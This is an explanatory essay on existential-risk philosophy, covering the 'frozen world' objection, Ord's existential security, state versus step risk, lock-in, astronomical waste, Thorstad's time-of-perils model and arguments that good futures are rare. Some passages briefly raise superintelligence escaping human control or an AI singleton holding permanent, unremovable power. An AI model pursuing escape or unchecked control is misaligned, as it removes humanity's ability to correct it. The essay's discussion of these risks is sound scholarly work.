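# Is a World Without Risk More Dangerous Than an Imperfect One? The Argument in AI Existential-Risk Thinking

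## What would a world without risk be, and why might it be dangerous?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosophers, economists and AI researchers who study such risks mostly agree that humanity should lower them, but disagree about how far to go and what to give up. Some want to reach a state in which almost nothing could destroy humanity, without gambling on the launch of AI far more intelligent than humans. Others think a world that safe would have its own dangers, and that an imperfect but open world might be better.

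Outlook India's opinion piece *The Most Dangerous Risk Of AI* gives the popular form of the objection, that "a perfect world is a frozen world". It imagines AI shaping government, technology and even morality by always searching for the one best answer. The result might be peaceful and fair, with no wars, mistakes or accidents, but nothing unexpected would ever happen again. The piece argues that human progress has come through failed theories, broken experiments and rebellions, so a world without them would stop progressing. It considers this outcome worse than extinction.

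A simple reply is that people cannot correct a mistake that has killed them. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), makes this point in an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the Los Angeles Review of Books. People learn from ordinary failures because they can examine what went wrong, find the fault and gather the political will to fix it, but an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to try again.

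Extinction also ends new art, science and philosophy, so a frozen world would be worse than extinction only if life in it were worse than no life at all, or if it ruled out something that extinction would leave possible. Extinction might leave room for successors. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. A single intelligence in permanent control of the galaxy could shut out those successors too. But these estimates are one philosopher's guesses, and the case against a risk-free world does not depend on them.

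### What counts as an existential risk

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, defined it as the risk of either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". Ord defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *What is existential security?*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Ord's book, lists three ways this could happen: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. In the interview with Fitch, Ord's examples of catastrophes with survivors are a ruined planet where people remain foragers forever and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

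The definition also covers societies that few people would call dystopian. A healthy, rich and contented society might settle on a mistaken view of what is worth doing and become unable to revise it. If the mistake keeps humanity from achieving most of what it could have, this flawed utopia is an existential catastrophe, even though nobody in it feels that anything is wrong.

By Ord's definition, a world permanently frozen in a poor condition has already suffered an existential catastrophe. The popular objection, read strictly, therefore doesn't count against removing existential risk. Ord could agree that such a world would be horrific and still say it is not free of existential risk.

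One practical reason to take the objection seriously is that measures that lower the chance of extinction may raise the chance of permanent stagnation, and people who watch only the extinction figure will miss the tradeoff. Ord makes a similar concession, saying that if institutions take to heart the idea that humanity must never fail, even once, they may "protectively overreach" and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way without anyone noticing.

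The word "drastic" is also vague, and it is unclear whether it covers a world that settles permanently at half the value it could have had. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which makes reducing existential risk the sole priority for altruists who care equally about people at all times. They argue that this exclusive focus would make sense if the likely futures were all either extremely good or close to worthless. In their short summary of the paper, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, they reject that picture and add that people now alive could influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. If many futures do lie in between, a world could have almost no existential risk and still be permanently much worse than it could have been.

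How much of the dispute is about words depends on how a writer defines existential risk. In the economic theory paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) count only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to roughly zero. Under this narrower definition, the contented but mistaken society is not a catastrophe, and humanity could eliminate existential risk by freezing a tolerable world in place, so the popular objection applies directly.

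Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what an existential catastrophe is. One choice she surveys is whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability). A frozen world can count as a catastrophe under only the second definition. If its rulers could reform it tomorrow but almost certainly never will, one might say that the potential remains even though the expected value is gone.

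### Three meanings of "no risk"

People who praise or attack a world without risk may have any of three worlds in mind.

One kind of world without risk has no everyday harm. The Outlook India article describes this world, where wars, accidents and mistakes have stopped and everything works.

A world without risk could also mean one with almost no existential risk, though plenty of ordinary trouble. Ord calls this existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". A civilisation might be able to deflect any asteroid, stop any outbreak before it spread and keep its most destructive weapons under firm control, while its citizens still crashed cars, lost elections, went bankrupt and published false theories. Ord wants humanity to reach this condition first, so that it can then take its time over a "long reflection" on what to do with its future. He does not ask for zero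 risk, which he considers impossible, and he thinks attempts to reach it may well be counter-productive.

In the remaining sense, a world without risk is one where only the transition to superintelligence is risk-free, meaning that it carries a negligible chance of permanent catastrophe. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of intellectual work. For example, all developers might agree to delay its launch, for decades if necessary, until they could show that the system would not escape human control or give a small group permanent power over everyone else. Everyday life during the delay would be as hazardous as it is now.

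Humanity could also achieve either existential security or a risk-free transition without the other. Developers might launch a superintelligence that had a one-in-ten chance of ruining everything, get lucky, and then achieve existential security by using it to hold down every other danger permanently. Or humanity might refuse that gamble and spend the following centuries exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

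The argument from wrong notes and broken experiments applies only to everyday harm. Its examples are all failures that somebody survived, studied and improved on. We can't infer anything about unrecoverable failures from the value of recoverable ones, and nobody will learn from human extinction. The argument also gives no reason to welcome a botched launch of superintelligence.

A critic needs a further premise to apply this argument to existential risk. One possible premise is that only an authority that controls everything could keep existential risk close to zero, and that such control would also eliminate everyday freedom and failure. Another is that people who never experience small failures lose the skill to handle large ones. Both are claims about how societies work and need their own evidence.

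### Risks that accumulate and risks that come once

Ord's definition requires that risk "stays low" because even a small risk accumulates over time. If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, which Ord puts at just 5% of the time it has survived so far. The chance of surviving even those 100 centuries would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it would keep falling towards zero as more centuries passed.

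Now suppose that the risk falls by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century, without limit, is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%.

The product settles above 90% because the risks themselves (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) add up to only 10 percentage points, however many centuries one includes. Only the total risk over all time has to be small, so the risk doesn't need to decline steadily. *What is existential security?* points out that a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

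Dangers of this kind are state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example that, if nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk in *Superintelligence*, arises only from the passage into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the passage takes. *State vs. step risk* offers AI as perhaps the clearest case.

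Suppose a background danger has a 0.1% chance of causing disaster each year, if it hasn't already. The chance of disaster is then about 9.5% over 100 years and 18% over 200. Suppose also that launching a superintelligence carries a 5% chance of disaster. That chance is the same whether the launch comes in ten years or fifty, unless people use the time to make the launch safer or rivals use it to make the launch more reckless. State risks, like the first, therefore give a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly, while transition risks, like the second, give no general reason to hurry or wait.

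The contributors also conclude that most existential risk comes from moving into new conditions rather than staying put, because state risks tend to be natural, transition risks tend to be man-made, and the man-made risks are much larger. This seems too quick, since nuclear weapons are man-made and the danger from them recurs every year that the arsenals exist. If people choose not to build superintelligence, they will still face accumulating dangers, and much of the disagreement over delay is about how large those dangers are.

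### Lock-in and the singleton

Lock-in is a state in which changing some values, beliefs or institutions has become impossible or extremely difficult. MacAskill explains in the Forethought essay why the idea is harder to define than that. A definition that requires escape to be impossible leaves out one of the central cases, in which the people in power could change course at any time but never do. Defining lock-in by persistence instead doesn't easily cover a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because its conditions keep changing even though it never leaves the cycle.

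The best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of the world locks in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterward. For instance, global values would lock in once powerful actors could no longer be expected to adopt any values outside a small remaining set. "Notable" and "significantly" have no exact thresholds, so there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence, in which early events steer later ones.

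Under this definition, a locked-in society could still have changing fashions, contested elections and a lively art scene, as long as its most important features stayed within a narrow range. Lock-in is not bad in itself, since a ban on slavery that nobody could ever repeal would count as lock-in. It becomes harmful when it makes a mistake permanent.

One way to hold dangers down everywhere at once would be to put a single authority in charge of everything. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could qualify, and so could a moral code if it spread to everyone and enforced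 itself. A singleton could still contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which is why the idea comes up so often in plans for a very safe world. Bostrom also thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable.

Critics argue that a world without risk could be dangerous in three ways. Its inhabitants could make a serious moral or factual mistake and never correct it. They could experience so few small failures that they would be unable to cope with a large, unforeseen one. Keeping them safe could also require a power that no one could ever remove.

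## Why do some argue that near-zero existential risk is worth a long delay?

The best-known argument for patience begins with how much is lost by waiting. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, assuming it has about 10^13 stars. If settlers could sustain 10 billion people around an average star, 10^23 people could live there at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so if a life lasts about a century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, Bostrom's estimate rises to about 10^29 lives per second.

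Bostrom argued that utilitarians who want to maximize well-being, and who count the happiness of extra people as a gain, should put reducing extinction risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay would lose only a small part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Writers who cite the argument now mostly use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from never expanding into space, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*.

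If the usable future lasts T years and each year is equally valuable, delaying its start by D years loses a fraction D/T of its value. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point adds at least 1% to its expected value. That gain therefore offsets a delay of at least T/100 years, which is 10 million years for a future of one billion years. Bostrom writes that a single percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of humanity's potential, because galaxies keep receding out of reach. At that rate, one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years.

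These calculations show how long a delay would be worth accepting for a given reduction in risk, but they don't show that delay would reduce risk, since state risks keep building up in the meantime.

The sums also depend on moral assumptions. Bostrom assumes that a person's welfare counts no less because many others are happy or because it comes later. People who hold a person-affecting view, which counts only those who exist or will exist whatever we choose, get a different answer. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by about 40 years each on Bostrom's estimate, a harm comparable to world poverty or disease. They may also have a reason to hurry, because people now alive might survive into a vastly better future, and each year of delay means some of them die of old age before reaching it. Bostrom thinks it unwarranted to put the chance of surviving that long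 below 1%. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh those deaths against the risk of catastrophe.

### The maxipok rule

Bostrom concluded in 2003 that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". In a 2013 paper he offered a rule of thumb, maxipok, for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for the good. Under this rule, they should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

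Maxipok is the rule of choosing the action with the best chance of avoiding catastrophe, regardless of how good the surviving world would be. Forethought gives an example in which this leads to the worse choice. A strong world government could cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but would lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of all future civilisation by 5%. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better option. But if survival without that loss is worth 1, the status quo has an expected value of 0.99 and the world government only 0.95.

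The result depends on how much risk the world government would remove. If the status quo carried the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for the period to 2100, its expected value would be about 0.83, and the world government would be the better choice. Maxipok is a reasonable shortcut when the danger is large and making the world safer sacrifices little of its value, but not when the remaining danger is already small.

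### Ord's sequence

Ord proposes that humanity should first reach existential security, then hold a long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. According to the passages collected in *What is existential security?*, the first stage requires people to escape the immediate dangers and to build norms and institutions that will keep later dangers small. Ord thinks they need to reach a point where they take new risks seriously and either manage them from the start or avoid them altogether, but they don't need to foresee every future risk. He compares total risk to a budget that has to last for all of humanity's future, so a generation that runs a large risk uses up what later generations would have needed.

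Existential security would give humanity time for the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects earlier statements of the idea, several from interviews with MacAskill. MacAskill supports the idea because humanity has often been confident and wrong about morality. Aristotle was clever and morally serious, yet he defended slavery as a precondition for some people having good things in life. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making equally serious mistakes, and a civilisation that spread through space before finding them might spread them too.

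MacAskill would therefore have humanity reduce the risk of extinction to "basically zero" and then spend perhaps 10,000 years working out what is valuable before making any irreversible commitment. In another interview he suggested a million years. Meanwhile, people would pursue only what looks good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more cooperation. He also thinks it would be reckless to build obedient AI systems and simply tell them to work out what is right and do it. He would rather the systems supply arguments and people make the judgments, at least at first.

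Ord estimates that humanity would lose about one part in 500,000 of its potential by spending 10,000 years on reflection, and about one part in 5,000 by spending a million years. Even a million years would therefore be worthwhile if reflection improved the expected value of what humanity did next by more than 0.02%, which is a very low threshold for anyone who thinks moral inquiry makes progress.

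Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA also quotes, doubts that survival gives later generations as much choice as this suggests. He argues that if careful people who are willing to change their minds end up in control, they will avoid most bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from worlds where something passes a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control, and he thinks preventing extinction does little good in those worlds. This is a serious problem for anyone who values survival mainly because they expect later generations to choose wisely, since those generations may never get to choose.

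Another objection is that the stages overlap. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* describes the worry that measures against existential risk constantly trade off against keeping moral options open. A surveillance system or world government built to achieve security might settle questions that Ord wants to leave for the reflection. The economist Robin Hanson rejects the whole proposal in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021).

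### Why low risk is not low enough

Suppose that the risk of existential catastrophe is r in every century. The chance of surviving one century is then 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of further centuries that humanity survives:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + … = (1 − r)/r.

If existential risk is one in six per century, humanity would survive five more centuries on average. Halving the risk to one in twelve, and keeping it there forever, would be an extraordinary political achievement, but it would raise the average only to eleven centuries. Even at 0.1% per century, the average is 999 centuries, or just under 100,000 years, while the case for patience relies on a future of billions of years.

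The same arithmetic limits how long people could safely reflect. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of completing a 10,000-year reflection, humanity would need to hold the annual risk to about one in a million, or one in 100 million for a million-year reflection. Ord and MacAskill put security first because a long delay is safe only once the annual risk is extremely low.

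### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses this arithmetic to attack the idea that reducing existential risk today is astronomically valuable. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) starts with a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk, and people can change only the risk in their own century. If the risk is one in six, halving it for this century alone raises the expected number of centuries from 5 to 5.5, and eliminating it for this century raises the number to 6. In general, cutting this century's risk by some fraction is worth that fraction of one century, whatever the initial risk, so no such effort can be worth more than one extra century.

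In Thorstad's model, lowering this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05 of a century, or five years. Bostrom's figure for the same percentage point is over 10 million years, because he assumes that a civilisation that survives this period will have an immense future. If each later century also carries a 20% risk, almost all of that expected future is lost.

An obvious response is that later centuries may be worth far more than this one. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. If people settled space at a fixed speed in every direction, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 present centuries, which is substantial but far below Bostrom's numbers. Lowering the risk in all future centuries doesn't make the argument work either. With constant value per century and a starting risk of 20%, a 10% cut in every century's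 risk is worth five-ninths of a present century, and a 90% cut is worth 45.

Thorstad concludes from these results that a high estimate of existential risk lowers the value of working to reduce it, unless one also expects the danger to pass. This is surprising because people who campaign against existential risk often cite high estimates of it. The astronomer Carl Sagan called a danger that passes a "time of perils". In the version of the model with a time of perils, risk stays at 20% per century for a while and then drops permanently to a much lower level. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

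| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk has large value only if the perils end soon and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to put great effort into surviving it. If it lasts a year, survival is almost hopeless, and the person would do better to make the remaining days pleasant.

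Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad says they give few details about how this would cut risk by orders of magnitude. Even if a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for everyone, it would have only twenty times as many people to protect. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at about one in 10,000 this century, a small part of his one-in-six estimate for total existential risk.

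Thorstad takes an economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, this can eventually drive risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the risks that worry most people in this field, from AI and engineered pathogens, come from new technology. The model also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but countries have an incentive to let others pay for global safety. A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, attributes the model's result mainly to its assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially, at a fast enough rate.

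Ord had already given some reasons to think that steady effort could make risk fall over time. Better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers would protect many later centuries as well as the present one. The number of new man-made dangers may also be limited, especially if technology eventually reaches a ceiling. Thorstad worries that risk could rise instead, because future technology will probably be much more powerful than today's and could be more destructive. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger over thousands of years.

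Defenders of the astronomical view can also reply that they don't need to be confident about the time of perils. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the perils end within two centuries and leave a risk of one in a trillion per century. By Thorstad's own formula, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century would still be worth about 160 million centuries in expectation. A sceptic could answer that 1% is far too high a probability for such extreme safety, or that tiny chances of vast rewards are a bad guide to action. But the reply shifts the dispute from the formula to how likely lasting safety is.

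AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a singleton, a single entity that could manage every existential risk. Thorstad leaves this possible route to safety aside because he thinks it raises too many questions for a single paper. People who rely on it have to accept the danger of a power that nobody could remove.

Even if this objection holds, a long delay could be worth as much as Bostrom thought, provided it makes lasting security more likely. But a delay that only makes the launch of superintelligence safer does little to secure the distant future if humanity then faces the same high risk from other sources every century.

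### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

The case for patience depends on seeing extinction as far worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but does not end humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this belief by comparing peace, a war that kills most people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to find the step from peace to mass death worse than the step from mass death to extinction. He thought the second step was worse, because only extinction destroys humanity's whole future.

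Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave a version of the test to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They asked participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the population, and total extinction. They then asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst whether the step from no deaths to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. The researchers counted extinction as "uniquely bad" for participants who chose the second step.

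They also varied the question. Some participants read about zebras instead of humans. Others read about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but killed nobody. Another group was reminded that humanity could have a long future even after a disaster, if it avoided extinction. A further group read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was better than the present in every way, with no wars, crime, depression or sadness.

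| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Humans become infertile | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopian future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit correctly predicted the majority view. Without a prompt, most people focused on the deaths, and by that measure killing 80% of people does most of the harm of killing everyone. Every variation raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, although the rise for infertility in the American sample was not statistically significant. The student result for the unprompted question is less reliable than the others, because a third of the students who saw it gave a different ranking and so never reached the main question.

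The utopian version had by far the largest effect. Like the reminder, it drew attention to the long term, but it also described the long-term future as wonderful, which raised the share by another 27 percentage points in both public samples. So most participants seem to share the philosophers' judgment about extinction once they believe the future would be very good. In a separate American sample of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues found that those who expected a better future also thought extinction was worse, and that the average participant expected a future only about as good as the present.

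The utopia in the experiment closely resembles the world that critics call frozen, since nobody in it fights wars or feels sad. But the researchers told participants that this future was better in every way, so nobody had to judge whether a life without conflict or sadness would be good. The 77% figure therefore should not be read as a rejection of the critics' view. Describing the same peaceful world without saying it was better would test their claim directly.

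More recent surveys show how far public priorities are from maxipok. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of its American and Chinese participants thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. But when 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another American sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority.

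Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower that threshold. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then asked the same question about human extinction. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in this group, compared with 20% among participants who had not considered the city. But the two groups differed little in the priority they gave extinction when they weighed it directly against problems such as healthcare and education.

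## How could a world that everyone enjoys still be a grave mistake?

People in a peaceful future like the one Schubert and colleagues described would have to judge for themselves whether they had left out anything important, and they could judge wrongly even if they were happy.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future might achieve only a small part of what humanity could have achieved, even though many people would call it about as good as a future could be.

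They measure this on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. A future worth more than 0.9 is a "eutopia", and one worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great". They set these values by comparing futures with gambles, so a future is worth 0.4 if it is as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction.

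Anyone who puts common-sense utopia below 0.5 must therefore think that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive. They add that one can hope for a gamble without being willing to choose it, since it may be very wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

Life in a future with a low score could still be good. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse writes that the joy and freedom in such a world would be entirely real and could far exceed all the good in history so far. The mistake would be grave because of what people had unknowingly given up.

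### Mistakes that societies fail to notice

Most people since the invention of farming have lived with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often no one, not even the victims, saw these as wrong. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making equally serious mistakes, and Williams (2015) gives two arguments for this view in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which much of society shares responsibility.

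Williams's inductive argument is that almost every other society has had terrible moral blind spots. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. They recognised the moral progress they had made without seeing how much more they needed to make, and Williams thinks we are in the same position.

His other argument applies even to a society the reader has designed. A society can go wrong on many separate issues, including abortion, prisons, world poverty and the treatment of animals. If we are 95% confident of avoiding catastrophe on each of 15 independent issues, the chance that we have avoided it on all of them is 0.95^15, or about 46%.

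That figure depends on how the issues are related. The chance of having made none of the 15 possible mistakes would be only 25% if they excluded one another, as punishing criminals too harshly excludes punishing them too leniently, and 95% if making any one meant making them all. Williams accepts that someone who denies that there are moral facts can reject all the possibilities at once. For anyone else, caution is little help, because on many of these issues either choice could be catastrophic. A country that fights fewer wars may avoid unjust killing but abandon people to tyrants.

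On a more hopeful reading of history, societies are getting better at finding their mistakes. The blog post *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who takes the decline of slavery, torture and genocidal war as a sign that people are moving towards objectively correct values. The post adds that if people are still improving, they probably have serious mistakes left to find. Modern people's approval of this trend is also unsurprising, since it led to their own values.

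Wealth and freedom might cure many present evils, but Moorhouse and MacAskill list several flaws that could remain in common-sense utopia. If creating happy lives is good, a civilisation that stayed in one solar system would forgo a vast number of them, and the people who never existed couldn't object. Humans might own digital minds, which could be wrong even if those minds enjoyed serving them. Giving digital minds full voting rights might also be a mistake if human values have special importance, because the minds could multiply quickly and outvote humans.

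A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would also have to choose between theories of wellbeing, because a future that is good on one theory could be poor on another. Health, money and education make people's lives better whether wellbeing consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in goods such as knowledge and friendship. But such a civilisation might fill the world with blissful beings that have no friends or understanding, or with rich and varied lives that contain far less pleasure than was possible. People could even engineer themselves to be satisfied with a mediocre result, so their contentment would be weak evidence that they had chosen well.

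### When one flaw cancels most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. A world of happy, free clones might then be far from ideal because it lacked diversity, even if it did well on everything else.

Suppose there are ten factors, and a society reaches 80% of the best possible level on each. If value is the average of the factors, the society achieves 80% of the possible value. If value is their product, it achieves

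0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. To achieve half of the possible value, it would need about 93% on every factor. A society with nine perfect factors and one at 5% would achieve only 5%.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

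These results depend heavily on the assumptions. At 80% on each factor, a society achieves 33% of the possible value if there are five factors and about 1% if there are twenty, and nobody knows how to count them. The results also depend on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get one issue right may well get the others right. If the five factors always rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would be worth at least half as much as one at the 99.9th percentile. The model also excludes futures worse than extinction, because no factor can fall below zero.

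The comparison with a human life partly supports the model. Someone with good friends, work and money but severe depression may have a life much closer to average than to excellent. But that life isn't worthless, and a society that did badly on diversity might likewise keep more of its value than multiplying the factors would suggest.

### Which theories of value make the best futures rare

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a separate argument that doesn't depend on multiplying factors. They ask how many likely futures would be mostly great if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. They call a theory of value "fussy" if very few of these futures would be mostly great under it, and "easygoing" if many would. Whether a theory is fussy depends largely on whether it is bounded, meaning that it sets a ceiling on how much value there can be.

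| Theory of value | Are mostly great futures rare? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources | Yes | Civilisation must use most of the reachable universe, and use it in nearly the best way |
| The value of the whole universe has a ceiling | Yes | Humanity's share is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources |
| Humanity's contribution has a low ceiling, with good and bad counted separately | Yes | A tiny proportion of bad things can cancel much of the good |
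| Humanity's contribution has a low ceiling, with bad subtracted from good first | No | Enough good makes up for a good deal of bad |

In the proportional theory, scale alone makes a common-sense utopia fall far short of the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society spanning the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Using every galaxy would also fall short if, as they expect, the very best uses of resources are far better than almost all others.

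Counting good and bad separately makes a theory fussy in another way. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star achieves half of the maximum possible value, and that an equal amount of bad subtracts just as much. If a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to something bad, it contains one star system's worth of bad. That cancels half of the maximum value, so the future cannot be mostly great however much good it contains.

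Subtracting the bad first avoids this. But suppose a future contains millions of galaxies of suffering and just enough happiness to balance it, so that it is worth no more than extinction. On this view, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible and conclude that easygoing theories are probably wrong.

Their conclusion is less secure than it may appear from the table, because the fussy theories have implausible consequences as well. On the proportional theory, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far more valuable than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will be more confident that this is wrong than that any general theory of value is right. And even if three of the four kinds of theory are fussy, fussy theories aren't necessarily three times as likely to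 be true.

Someone unsure which theory is right needs a way to compare the stakes under each. Moorhouse and MacAskill try several methods on a choice between two options. The safe option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia.

If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is assumed to be equally large under every theory, the safe option is much better than the ambitious one, which is worse than extinction. If the theories are scaled so that none has higher stakes overall, the safe option is only slightly better. If the theories are compared pair by pair to find judgments they share, the ambitious option looks far better. Because the ranking depends on the method of comparison, even people who accept most of the case against easy utopias can reasonably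 prefer the safer world.

### Would people find the best future anyway?

A rare kind of future may still be likely if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers looked for the ones that could. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people might find the best futures in the same way, especially with superintelligent advisers to correct their errors of reasoning and fact.

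Forethought doubts that most people would agree on what is best and then act on it. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to follow them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions, even if they all reason perfectly. Two people could both decide to maximise happiness and still disagree about which experiences are happiest.

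Forethought estimates that current billionaires give away only around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Greater wealth may therefore not make people much more generous, even though they would benefit less from spending more on themselves.

Trade is more promising because it needs only a minority to care about the right things. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. People who cared about digital minds could also pay others to treat those minds well.

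Trade works less well between groups that each want all the resources for a different purpose. It could also go badly wrong if people used threats. A group could threaten to create suffering unless others met its demands. Under theories that give great weight to suffering, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

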